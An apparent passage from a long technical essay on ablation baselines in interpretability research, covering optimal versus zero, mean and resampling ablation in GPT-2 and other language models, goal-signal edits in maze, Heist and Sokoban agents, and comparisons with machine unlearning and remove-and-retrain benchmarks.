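Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which A is constant. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on x. A replacement that depends on x could equal the original activation, which would make the loss 0.

There is no general formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the loss. They point out that the mean is already optimal if the later layers respond linearly and the loss is squared error. Suppose the later layers only multiply the activation by w, and the activation has mean m and standard deviation σ. The average losses are then:

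- w²σ² for mean ablation;
- w²(σ² + m²) for zero ablation;
- 2w²σ² for resampling, because the original and the replacement vary independently.

In the linear case, resampling does exactly twice as much damage as mean ablation, and zero ablation does about as much as mean ablation if the activation's mean m is small compared with its standard deviation σ. But the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean about 18 times its standard deviation, so zero ablation would do about 330 times as much damage as mean ablation, even if everything later in the network were linear.

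### Optimal ablation in GPT-2

Li and Janson tested the method on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They separately ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which process each token's vector on its own. Their loss was the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. For counterfactual ablation, they took activations from the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names.

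| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered sentences | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

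For the median component, replacing the zero with a better constant removes almost nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation. In the linear case, such a constant would leave 100% of the loss under mean ablation and 50% of the loss under resampling. The comparison is rough because the loss is different, but GPT-2's later layers evidently do not respond linearly to these replacements.

The rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the components in the same order of importance, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Li and Janson count optimal ablation's high correlation with counterfactual ablation in its favour, because counterfactual ablation keeps most of the sentence and so avoids many contradictions. This is moderate support at best, since counterfactual ablation can also give the model misleading information. The two methods give similar losses for the median component, but the average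 loss is more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation, so ablating a few components must do much more damage under that method. These are probably the components that carry names, because the altered sentence supplies a wrong name, while an uninformative constant would supply none.

The differences remain large when the experimenter ablates most of the model. Li and Janson searched for circuits that could do the task with everything else ablated. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections intact, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Counterfactual ablation preserves more information about the sentence than optimal ablation does, so its higher loss suggests that it misled the model.

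Another possible explanation is that the trained constants help with the task. Li and Janson limited this risk by training one constant per component, since a separate constant for every connection might have added to the model's computing capacity. But even one constant per component can adjust the model in many places.

The baseline used to replace the rest of the model also changes how close a known circuit looks to the best available one. When Li and Janson used mean ablation, resampling or counterfactual ablation, their search found circuits smaller than the one Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, with losses 84–85% lower. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower.

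Resampling did relatively little damage on a second task, in which the model completes the year when an event ended. That task's prompts all share one template, so two random prompts differ only in the event and the years. The name-completion prompts come from several templates, so two of them can differ at almost every word, and resampling then supplies activations that conflict with the current sentence in many irrelevant ways.

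Li and Janson also studied where GPT-2 XL, a larger model, retrieves facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They corrupted the vectors for the subject's name, then restored the original activations in a few layers and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. Adding random noise to the vectors lowered the probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and replacing them with a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%.

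Restoring a group of five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the loss with noise and 42.6% with the constant (for layers 30 to 34). For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and only 1.7% with the constant. Li and Janson trained the constant to make the recovery as complete as possible, which partly explains the higher peak. That training can't explain the smaller effects in the middle layers, so the constant probably does separate important layers from unimportant ones better than noise does.

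Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not eliminate spoofing. If every value of a component strongly indicates a particular input, no constant can be neutral. The best constant may also activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task, although they think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task.

Training a network with dropout would teach it to treat a zero as a missing activation. Zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately, but the training would change the network being studied. Dropout tends to spread the same calculation over many components, which makes each one look less important.

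### What the optimal constant does to a goal

The made-up agent's goal signal, g, is equally often 2 and 6, which gives a pursuit of 0 or 3. Suppose the experimenter chooses the constant that gives the lowest squared error against the intact agent's pursuit. If pursuit is fixed at q, the average error is

½q² + ½(3 − q)²

This is lowest at q = 1.5. Pursuit is g − 3 in this range, so the optimal constant is g = 4.5, and the agent pursues at 1.5 on every input.

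| Replacement | Pursuit | Average squared error in pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | 4.5 |
| Mean, g = 4 | 1 on every input | 2.5 |
| Optimal, g = 4.5 | 1.5 on every input | 2.25 |
| Resampling | 0 or 3 at random | 4.5 |
| Fixed at 2, goal inactive | 0 on every input | 4.5 |

The optimal constant preserves the average strength of pursuit exactly. The agent no longer registers whether a target is in view, but it makes the best compromise between chasing absent targets and ignoring visible ones. Its performance is a good measure of how well the model could do without the information. But an agent without the goal would not make that compromise, because it would have no reason to pursue anything.

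Fixing g at 2 stops the pursuit but has twice the error of the optimal constant. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the extra error is spoofing, since a signal of 2 makes the agent treat a scene with a target as if it had none. This is correct if the aim is to measure lost information. But someone who wants the agent to behave as if the target did not matter has to accept this "error", because it comes from the agent no longer acting on its goal as the intact agent does.

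Zero ablation, resampling and the goal-inactive value also all have a squared error of 4.5, although they produce very different agents and resampling doesn't stop the pursuit. Including the disruptive unit would raise the error for zero ablation to 5.5, but the errors for the other two would still be equal.

Using the KL divergence wouldn't help, because the best constant can still produce the average. Suppose an agent turns towards a location with probability 0.9 if the target is there and 0.1 if it isn't, and the two cases are equally common. If only the ablated component distinguishes them, the best constant gives a probability of 0.5. Other losses can change which constant is optimal. With absolute error instead of squared error, every level of pursuit from 0 to 3 has the same average error of 1.5, so the optimal constant is not unique.

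The result also depends on how often the goal is active. If a target is in view on a fraction p of inputs, the squared error is lowest when pursuit is 3p. An optimal constant fitted to inputs with p = 0.01 would almost stop the agent's pursuit, while one fitted to inputs that all contain a target would leave it at full strength. Mean ablation has the same problem, and the remedy for both is to use only scenes without a target.

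### When zero and mean ablation agree

Researchers sometimes repeat an experiment with a second baseline to check that the result is robust. This check works only if the two baselines change the network in different enough ways.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, which covers 67 points of English grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. For each point, they found the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activation size differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated these units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability on held-out pairs.

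Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points under zero ablation and 7.88 under mean ablation. In five of the models, the correlation between the falls under the two methods was between 0.988 and 0.999. It was 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues explain that the average activations were close to zero in the five models with high correlations, with magnitudes of about 0.0001 or less, but often significantly different from zero in GPT-2 XL.

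So in those five models the two ablations were almost the same intervention, and their agreement is very weak evidence that the results are robust. They describe the mean as a single average over all units in all layers, at the last word of the grammatical sentences. Such an average is more likely to be near zero, because positive and negative activations can cancel even if individual units have means far from zero. Replacing each unit's activation with that unit's own mean would have been a much better test.

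*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the baselines in five models on six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, it selects the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consists of the components selected in at least half of the examples. The paper then ablates each task's circuit and measures accuracy on that task and the others. Mean ablation replaces each circuit component's activation at each position with its average over altered prompts for the task being tested.

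Accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 across 180 combinations of model and tasks. This is better evidence of agreement than the near-zero means in the grammar experiment, because each component had its own mean at each position. But the ablations are drastic, and removing a large share of a model's MLP blocks is likely to ruin most tasks whatever replaces them. A high correlation mainly requires the two methods to agree on which ablations are severe and which are mild.

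Small differences are less reliable. The same experiments measure how much more a task's performance drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is. With one of the two ways of selecting components, this difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. According to the paper, differences this small carry too little signal for a correlation between the methods to be informative.

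Agreement was also lower for circuits made of individual neurons. When a circuit included neurons found in at least half of the examples, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were selected. Raising the threshold to three-quarters increased the correlation to 0.98 or 0.97. How closely the baselines agree can therefore depend on the threshold used to define the circuit.

The baseline can determine the conclusion when researchers compare groups of components and the effects are moderate. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because mean ablation did not distinguish heads associated with reasoning from the comparison heads. The table gives some of its results for two models fine-tuned to imitate a stronger reasoning model. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each group has about 5 to 10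 heads, and the numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 1.5B model, GPQA | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 18.6 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Associated with reasoning | 26.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| From the model before fine-tuning | 30.0 | 53.0 | 12.1 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

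Zero ablation separates the groups in the smaller model, but not consistently. The reasoning heads matter more on AIME than the heads from the earlier model, but less on AMC. In the larger model, zeroing any of the three groups raises the AIME score. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so four more correct answers raise the score from 40.0 to 53.3.

The zeros in the last row look like a breakdown. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that had lost only its knowledge could still get about a quarter right by guessing. The intact model scores below that, which suggests that many of its answers are unusable. After the ablation, apparently none were usable. The trivia heads might contain information that every task needs. Or they might supply a large constant, in which case replacing it with zero would break the model, as it does with massive activations. Mean ablation of the same heads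 would help distinguish these explanations.

In the test on Gemma-2-2B described earlier, a single head's effect on the repetition feature had opposite signs under zero and mean ablation. A researcher who ranked heads by their effects would have named different heads as the cause depending on which ablation they used.

### Comparing with random parts of equal size

Removing any large enough part of a network will harm it, so an ablation needs a control. The usual control is to ablate a random set of components of the same size. If ablating the selected set does no more damage than ablating the random set, the experiment provides no evidence that the selected components have a special role.

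Kryvosheieva and colleagues included this control for their grammar units. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the seven models, in percentage points.

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, 0.5% of units | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| Zero, 1% of units | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Zero, 5% of units | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| Mean, 1% of units | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

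Removing the selected units does about the same damage under zero and mean ablation, so the two results would look equivalent without the random-unit control. But removing random units does more than three times as much damage under mean ablation as under zero ablation, so the damage specific to the selected units falls from 5.93 points to 2.06.

Most of that change presumably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma. In the other five models the mean was practically zero, so setting random units to the mean should have had almost the same effect as zeroing them. If those five results did not change, mean ablation of random units must have lowered the scores of GPT-2 XL and Gemma by about 14 points more on average than zero ablation did. A plausible reason is that setting many unrelated units to one shared non-zero value creates a new disturbance in the residual stream. This would be spoofing, and the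 control detects it because random units have no particular connection with grammar.

The control also matters when comparing ablations of different sizes. Zeroing 5% of the units does twice as much damage as zeroing 1%, but zeroing the same number of random units does most of that damage. A larger ablation can therefore have a larger effect while providing weaker evidence about the selected components.

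Equal size is not always enough. MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but as much as 41% of some of the circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A random sample from the whole model would consist almost entirely of attention heads, which may be much less damaging to remove. The paper therefore draws its control from outside the circuit and matches both the number and the type of components. It then defines a circuit's necessity as

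necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

For example, if a model's accuracy is 80% when intact, 60% with the control ablated and 20% with the circuit ablated, the necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. With one method of selecting components, average necessity was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. With the other method, it was 0.11 and 0.14. The selection method made a much larger difference here than the baseline did.

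Full matching by type is not always possible. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% has 23 components, and in some of the model's circuits more than nine-tenths of these are MLP blocks. A circuit with 20 MLP blocks leaves six outside it, too few for a fully matched control.

Even a well-matched random set is a fairly easy control to beat, because ablating a component that every task needs does more damage on any task than ablating a random one. A harder control is to ablate the circuit for a different task. Many of the circuits of heads and MLP blocks passed the random control but failed this one, because ablating one task's circuit harmed another task about as much as its own. The circuits of individual neurons did better. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another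 task's neurons. Name completion was an exception, because ablating its own neuron circuit did not change its accuracy.

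## What happened when goal signals were removed from maze agents?

Mini and colleagues tried several replacements for the same goal signal in the same agent, so the results can be compared directly. Their maze agent has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It has no memory of earlier steps. Another team had trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner.

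Mini and colleagues then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They analysed about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps. So the cheese goal is not equally active in every maze, and an agent that walks past distant cheese after an edit might have done the same without the edit.

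The table lists the main interventions. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the agent's activations with cheese in the maze and without it.

| Intervention | What the agent did | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Setting channel 55 to zero | Sought the cheese slightly less | A fainter target |
| Resampling the 11 cheese channels from a maze with cheese elsewhere | Changed its preferred action at 40% of forks | A moved target |
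| Resampling them from a maze with cheese in the same place | Changed its preferred action at 11% of forks | The same target, with some side effects |
| Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 | Often went to the matching place in the maze | A false target |
| Subtracting the cheese vector | Mostly ignored the cheese | A hidden target |
| Adding random noise of similar size | Moved somewhat incoherently | General damage |

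### Zeroing one channel

Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, set channel 55 to zero and compared the agent's behaviour in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues report in their original online write-up that this "reliably but subtly" weakened cheese-seeking and had no other effects. They judged this from plots of the agent's moves and do not give a number.

The channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, which are positive around the cheese and usually about −0.2 elsewhere. Without cheese, they are presumably about −0.2 everywhere, so zero is close to the channel's normal value when there is no goal. The next block of layers also begins with a ReLU, which turns −0.2 into zero, although a second path around the ReLU preserves the difference. Zero ablation was therefore probably a fairly accurate way to remove this channel's signal. The effect was small, most likely because ten other channels, and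 any mechanisms the researchers had not found, still carried the cheese's location.

Zero ablation is less suitable in the same agent's last convolutional layer, where some channels appear to signal a direction, such as "go up". Many of these channels are often near zero, but one ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero puts it far outside its usual range.

Zeroing a direction channel can even make the agent reach the cheese more often. In a separate experiment on 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, zeroing a "go up" channel raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%. The channel often has high values when the path to the top-right corner leads up, even if the cheese is elsewhere. Zeroing it probably weakened a signal that was leading the agent away from the cheese, though a researcher who looked only at the success rate might conclude that it had strengthened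 the cheese goal.

### Moving the target

The resampling results at forks suggest that the eleven channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues also resampled the channels in 30 mazes and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, which gave weaker support for this conclusion.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
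|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% change should be close to zero, but it is larger than the change from resampling the other channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They also note that the average does not distinguish many small changes from a few important ones. At many squares, the routes to the cheese and the corner start with the same move, so changing the cheese's location would make little difference there.

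Resampling can also appear to remove a target when it has only moved it. When the replacement activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually headed for the top-right corner. The channels may well have conveyed the new location, but the agent is less likely to pursue cheese that far from the top-right corner even when the cheese is really there. If an experimenter drew only such mazes, the agent would appear to have stopped pursuing cheese.

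Mini and colleagues could also create a target by changing a single number. The layer has 32,768 activations, and setting one of those in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. They chose this value by hand after trying a range. To measure the effect, they took the shortest path from the start to each square and computed

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where n is the number of moves and pᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which allows a fair comparison between short and long paths.

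In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. The probabilities of the moves along a path multiply, so if every move had the average probability, the agent would be about four times as likely to complete a 20-move path with the eleven-channel edit.

These mazes contained no cheese, so before the edit the agent behaved much like one without the cheese goal. Yet setting one activation to a positive value was often enough to make the agent pursue a location. This is direct evidence that the tendency to pursue a location remains in the network while the signal is inactive.

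### Subtracting the cheese vector

Let a(c, p) be the activations at the edited layer when there is cheese in the maze and the agent is at square p. Let a(∅, p) be the activations in the same maze without cheese. If s is the starting square, the cheese vector is

v = a(c, s) − a(∅, s)

Mini and colleagues computed v once for each maze and subtracted it at every step. Over 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the agent's probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork. The agent usually headed for the top-right region instead. Adding v had almost no effect.

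It might seem obvious that this would work, because subtracting the difference that the cheese makes should leave the activations the agent would have had without cheese. That is exactly true at the starting square, where

a(c, s) − v = a(∅, s)

But at any other square p, the result is

a(c, p) − v = a(∅, p) + [a(c, p) − a(∅, p)] − [a(c, s) − a(∅, s)]

The first bracket is what the cheese adds to the activations when the agent is at p, and the second is what it adds when the agent is at the start. They cancel only if the cheese's contribution does not depend on the agent's position. For example, if the cheese adds 4 to some activation when the agent is at the start and 6 when the agent is near the cheese, the subtraction leaves 2. Convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, so the contribution is most likely to change when the agent is near the cheese.

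Mini and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of this size would stop the agent from seeking cheese. They added random numbers of about the same magnitude as those in the cheese vector, which made the agent somewhat incoherent. The cheese vector did not make it incoherent, so the vector's effect is not just general damage. However, random noise is not a very close control because it lacks the vector's spatial pattern.

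A cheese vector from another maze is a better control. Subtracting one usually had no effect if the cheese was in different places in the two mazes. It did make the agent ignore the cheese when the locations were the same, and often when they were within about two squares of each other. The effect therefore depends on matching the cheese's location, and subtracting just any cheese vector isn't enough.

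The researchers then compared the edited agent with the unedited agent in the same maze without cheese. The behaviour matched in two of the mazes they show and differed in another. They conclude that hiding the cheese approximates the subtraction well but does not fully explain its effect. The comparison is visual, and they do not report how often the behaviours matched. When the two brackets differ, the edited activations are not the ones the cheese-free maze would produce, which could explain some of the mismatches.

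The researchers had less success weakening the agent's preference for the top-right corner. They made a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that a path reached its extreme top-right square, then subtracting the agent's activations in the original maze from its activations in the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

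One possible reason is that the corner goal was active in both mazes. Every maze has a top-right corner, even if an experimenter removes the cheese, so the agent could head toward the corner in either one. The difference between their activations would then contain some extra attraction to the corner but not the whole goal. Averaging over reference inputs that all activate the goal has the same problem.

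### Does the agent lose sight of the cheese or the desire for it?

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector might stop the agent from seeing cheese at one location. On this view, later layers respond as if there were no cheese there, and adding the vector does little because the agent can already see the cheese. A commenter on the write-up by Mini and colleagues raised a similar objection to calling channel 55 part of the agent's motivation. If the channel changes when the cheese moves, it may just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is.

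One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the calculation that attracts the agent to a place, which is the cheese's location if there is cheese. Changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is would then be one way of changing its motivation. The team also replied that different cheese channels seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions, so they do more than store copies of one belief.

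The commenter agreed that motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. It would be hard to predict how a changed belief would affect the complicated plans such an agent could make. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for whatever parts of an agent allow more reliable control.

An agent that could not detect the cheese and one that detected it but had no tendency to pursue it would both head for the corner, so the comparison with the cheese-free maze cannot distinguish them.

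The vector has to match the cheese's location, which is better evidence. An agent that had lost its tendency to pursue cheese would ignore it everywhere, but the edited agent still seeks cheese if the vector comes from a maze with cheese in another place. This strongly suggests that the edit removes information about cheese at a particular location and leaves that tendency intact. The false-target experiments suggest the same.

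The researchers' broader definition is reasonable for predicting this agent's route. If the agent uses the cheese's location only to pursue the cheese, hiding the cheese and removing the desire for it have the same effect in that maze. But the definition counts a change in information as a change in motivation, so it doesn't help determine whether an ablation removed the agent's tendency to pursue the cheese or only its information about where the cheese is.

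Another commenter suggested repeating the subtraction at other layers. Subtracting the cheese from the input image would erase it, and the commenter expected much the same at later layers that are still decoding the image. The layer at which the subtraction stopped working would then show where the agent begins to plan. This is a useful idea, but the test would have to exclude the starting square, because there the subtraction exactly reproduces the cheese-free activations at every layer, including those that determine the action.

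It would also help to compare the edited agent with one that never learned to seek cheese outside the corner region. Two networks from the same training project may be suitable. One was trained with the cheese always in the corner square, and the other with the cheese always in the 2×2 block around it. Mini and colleagues report that neither network pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, and they left both out of their analysis of what attracts the agent to cheese.

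### The agent that collects keys and a gem

A 2026 study looked at an agent that plays the game Heist, where it has to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key in turn to open matching locks, and then reach a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers. Even in mazes without locks, where it could go straight to the gem, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

The researchers placed each of four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor, and the same channels responded to all of them, but at different levels. They had expected separate channels for separate objects, like the maze agent's cheese channels. Over whole games, these channels' activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected the objects there. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average activation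 went from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

A zero activation therefore seems to mean roughly that nothing is left to do at that location. To test this, the researchers used a cross-shaped maze with an object in each of its four arms and no locks. They held the activations for some arms at zero but left the maze unchanged. In 100% of tests, the agent went to an arm they had not set to zero. It still avoided the zeroed arms when they shuffled the objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

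This is good evidence that the activations mark places to visit and not particular objects. The edit used a value within the normal range for these channels, although the rest of the network still received an image with an object in the arm. The agent kept navigating and pursued another object, so the edit did not cause general damage.

But an agent that acts as if an objective is finished differs from one that never had it, and the difference should show in a maze with locks. If the agent acted as if it had already collected the blue key, it would presumably head for the green key and be blocked by the blue lock. An agent that pursued the gem, but not the blue key for its own sake, would still collect the blue key because it needed the key to reach the gem. The cross maze has no locks, so it cannot distinguish these two agents.

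The researchers also changed the agent's target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. When they added 4.8 in the last convolutional layer, the agent collected the green key first 94% of the time. They explain that this offset makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key. The agent could still navigate, although at more extreme offsets it more often failed to collect anything.

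This explanation fits the switch from blue to green, but not all the other results. An offset of −5.8 in the same layer made the agent choose the red key in 52% of runs. A negative offset should make the game look less advanced, so it is unclear why the agent would skip to the last key. In the second layer, a positive offset of only 0.30 made the agent choose the red key 75% of the time. The researchers are unsure why negative offsets have this effect and say it is hard to predict which offset will produce which target.

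They also acknowledge that the offsets push the network off-distribution, so intact navigation doesn't prove that an edit has kept the network in a normal state. Because the agent could still move through the maze, a researcher could reasonably describe the result as a changed target, but this doesn't show that the network normally changes targets in the same way.

Steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used were much less effective in this agent. One possible reason is that its channels do not represent each object separately, so a vector for one object may also change the signals for the others. The study covers one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and it is unclear how common this kind of representation is.

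### Plans and reflexes in other agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that one such agent represents its own future moves and those of the boxes, and that changing these representations can steer it towards a different plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found 59 channels in a similar agent that store its planned paths. The other 37 mostly represent the next action, the locations of objects, or nothing that they could identify.

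This agent has a memory that carries activations from one step to the next. To test the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set their stored values to zero, then let the network recompute the activations from the current observation, so later layers received the new values instead of zeros. This removes information accumulated over earlier steps while keeping the activations closer to those that occurred in training.

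| Channels whose memory the researchers cleared | Drop in the rate of solved puzzles |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between equal numbers of channels is good evidence that long-term plans are mainly in the path channels, but it does not show that clearing these channels removes the goal of getting boxes onto targets. Several of the 37 other channels represent target locations. Clearing their memory did little harm, probably because the agent can see the targets at every step and recompute their locations. An agent with no memory of its plan may still be trying to solve the puzzle but doing it badly.

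Zero and negative activations also have different meanings in the Sokoban agent than in the key-collecting agent. In the Sokoban agent's path channels, positive activations indicate planned moves and negative ones mark obstacles, which cause the agent to abandon that part of the path. In the key-collecting agent, negative activations mark places it still has to go.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also swapped activations between runs of a language model that navigates a grid, using activations from runs in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. In control swaps between runs where the best action should stay the same, the model's action did not change in any of 144 cases.

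This rules out damage that would make the model act at random, but it is a limited check on whether the goal survived. The replacement activations came from a run that already supported the same action. If they encoded the chosen action as well as the goal, the model could repeat that action even if the swap had disrupted its representation of the goal.

Some agents may have no separate goal signal to replace. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studies a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes given only the agent's observations did just as well. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

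Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and copied some of the changed weights into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the fine-tuned one on the new task. The researcher interprets these as weights for goal-specific reflexes, which make certain actions more likely under the right conditions. The researcher found no sign of a general planning process that could be given any goal.

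Despite the failed steering, the activations could still contain a goal representation that the linear probes missed. The weight experiment strengthened goals and did not try to remove one. But if the agent's interest in cows is a reflex triggered directly by seeing a cow, replacing an activation could hide the cow or block the resulting action, while the reflex would remain in the weights.

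## How could one tell a missing goal from a corrupted one?

The natural comparison is with a matched model, trained in the same way as the original except that it never acquires the goal. If the ablated model acts like the matched one wherever the goal would have made a difference, that is good evidence that the ablation imitates the goal's absence.

To build a matched agent, a researcher has to decide what to leave out of its training. Suppose the original agent learned to collect coins on its way to an exit. An agent trained in mazes without coins might react unpredictably to coins, so it's probably better to keep them and remove the reward for collecting them. Even then, the two agents will have had different experiences. The original agent spent part of its training in side passages, so it may be better at finding its way out of them, and it would keep that skill after an ablation.

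Matched agents also differ from one another because training involves random choices, including the starting weights. A researcher should therefore train several and check whether the ablated agent falls within their range. The ablated agent also keeps all the weights that the goal shaped, which no matched agent has, so it can behave identically to a matched agent now and still diverge from it under further training.

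### Retraining without the data

The same problems arise in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data, for example because someone has asked a company to delete their data. The standard is a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data, and most evaluations compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of the retrained one.

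Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that if two models have equal outputs but represent their inputs differently, a single training step on their last layers can make their outputs diverge. Suppose two networks each multiply one activation by one weight. The first has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, and the second has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1, so both output 2. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its activation. If the step adds 0.1 times the activation, the weights become 2.1 and 1.2, and the outputs become 2.1 and 2.4.

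They also show that deleting data can cause a retrained network to learn something new. In their mathematical example, every input contains an easy clue and a hard one. The easy clue always indicates the right label. The hard clue is the product of two numbers, and its sign agrees with the label in most of the data but disagrees in a small group, where the numbers are larger. If that group is 1% of the data, the product averages 0.01 in favour of the label in the other 99% and 0.99 against it in the small group. These cancel:

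0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A network trained on all the data never learns the hard clue. Once the small group is removed from the data, the hard clue is reliable, and a retrained network eventually relies on it so heavily that the easy clue becomes negligible. Ablating the original network could not produce this result, because that network has no representation of the hard clue. Likewise, an agent that never learned to collect coins may have learned something else that ablation cannot produce.

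To see how much this matters in practice, Dolgova and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and then removed 20 of the classes with eight unlearning methods. Features can vary between training runs, so they compared sets of 20 models instead of single ones. They then froze all but the last layer of each model and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The retrained models reached 90.29% accuracy, while the unlearned ones ranged from 75.46% to 89.69%. Unlearned models that lacked more of the retrained models' features were generally less accurate.

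They then edited the activations of unlearned models, adding features that only the retrained models had and removing those that the retrained models lacked. With these edits, the models' behaviour after further training was closer to that of the retrained models. Adding random features did not improve flower recognition in the same way, so the missing features probably caused much of the loss.

But the original models, with nothing removed, scored 89.71% on flowers, so by this measure alone, doing nothing would look like almost perfect unlearning. A comparison with a matched model has to include situations where the removed thing would matter.

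### Removing an input and retraining

Research on feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a network's decision, also uses retraining as a standard. A simple way to check an estimate is to blank out the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much accuracy drops. But the network never saw such images in training, so accuracy may drop just because they are unfamiliar.

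*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposed ROAR, or "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-ranked inputs from all the data and trains new networks on what is left, five times for each setting. If accuracy still drops, the removed inputs contained information that the new networks could not get elsewhere. In a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone, when the informative ones began to disappear. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone.

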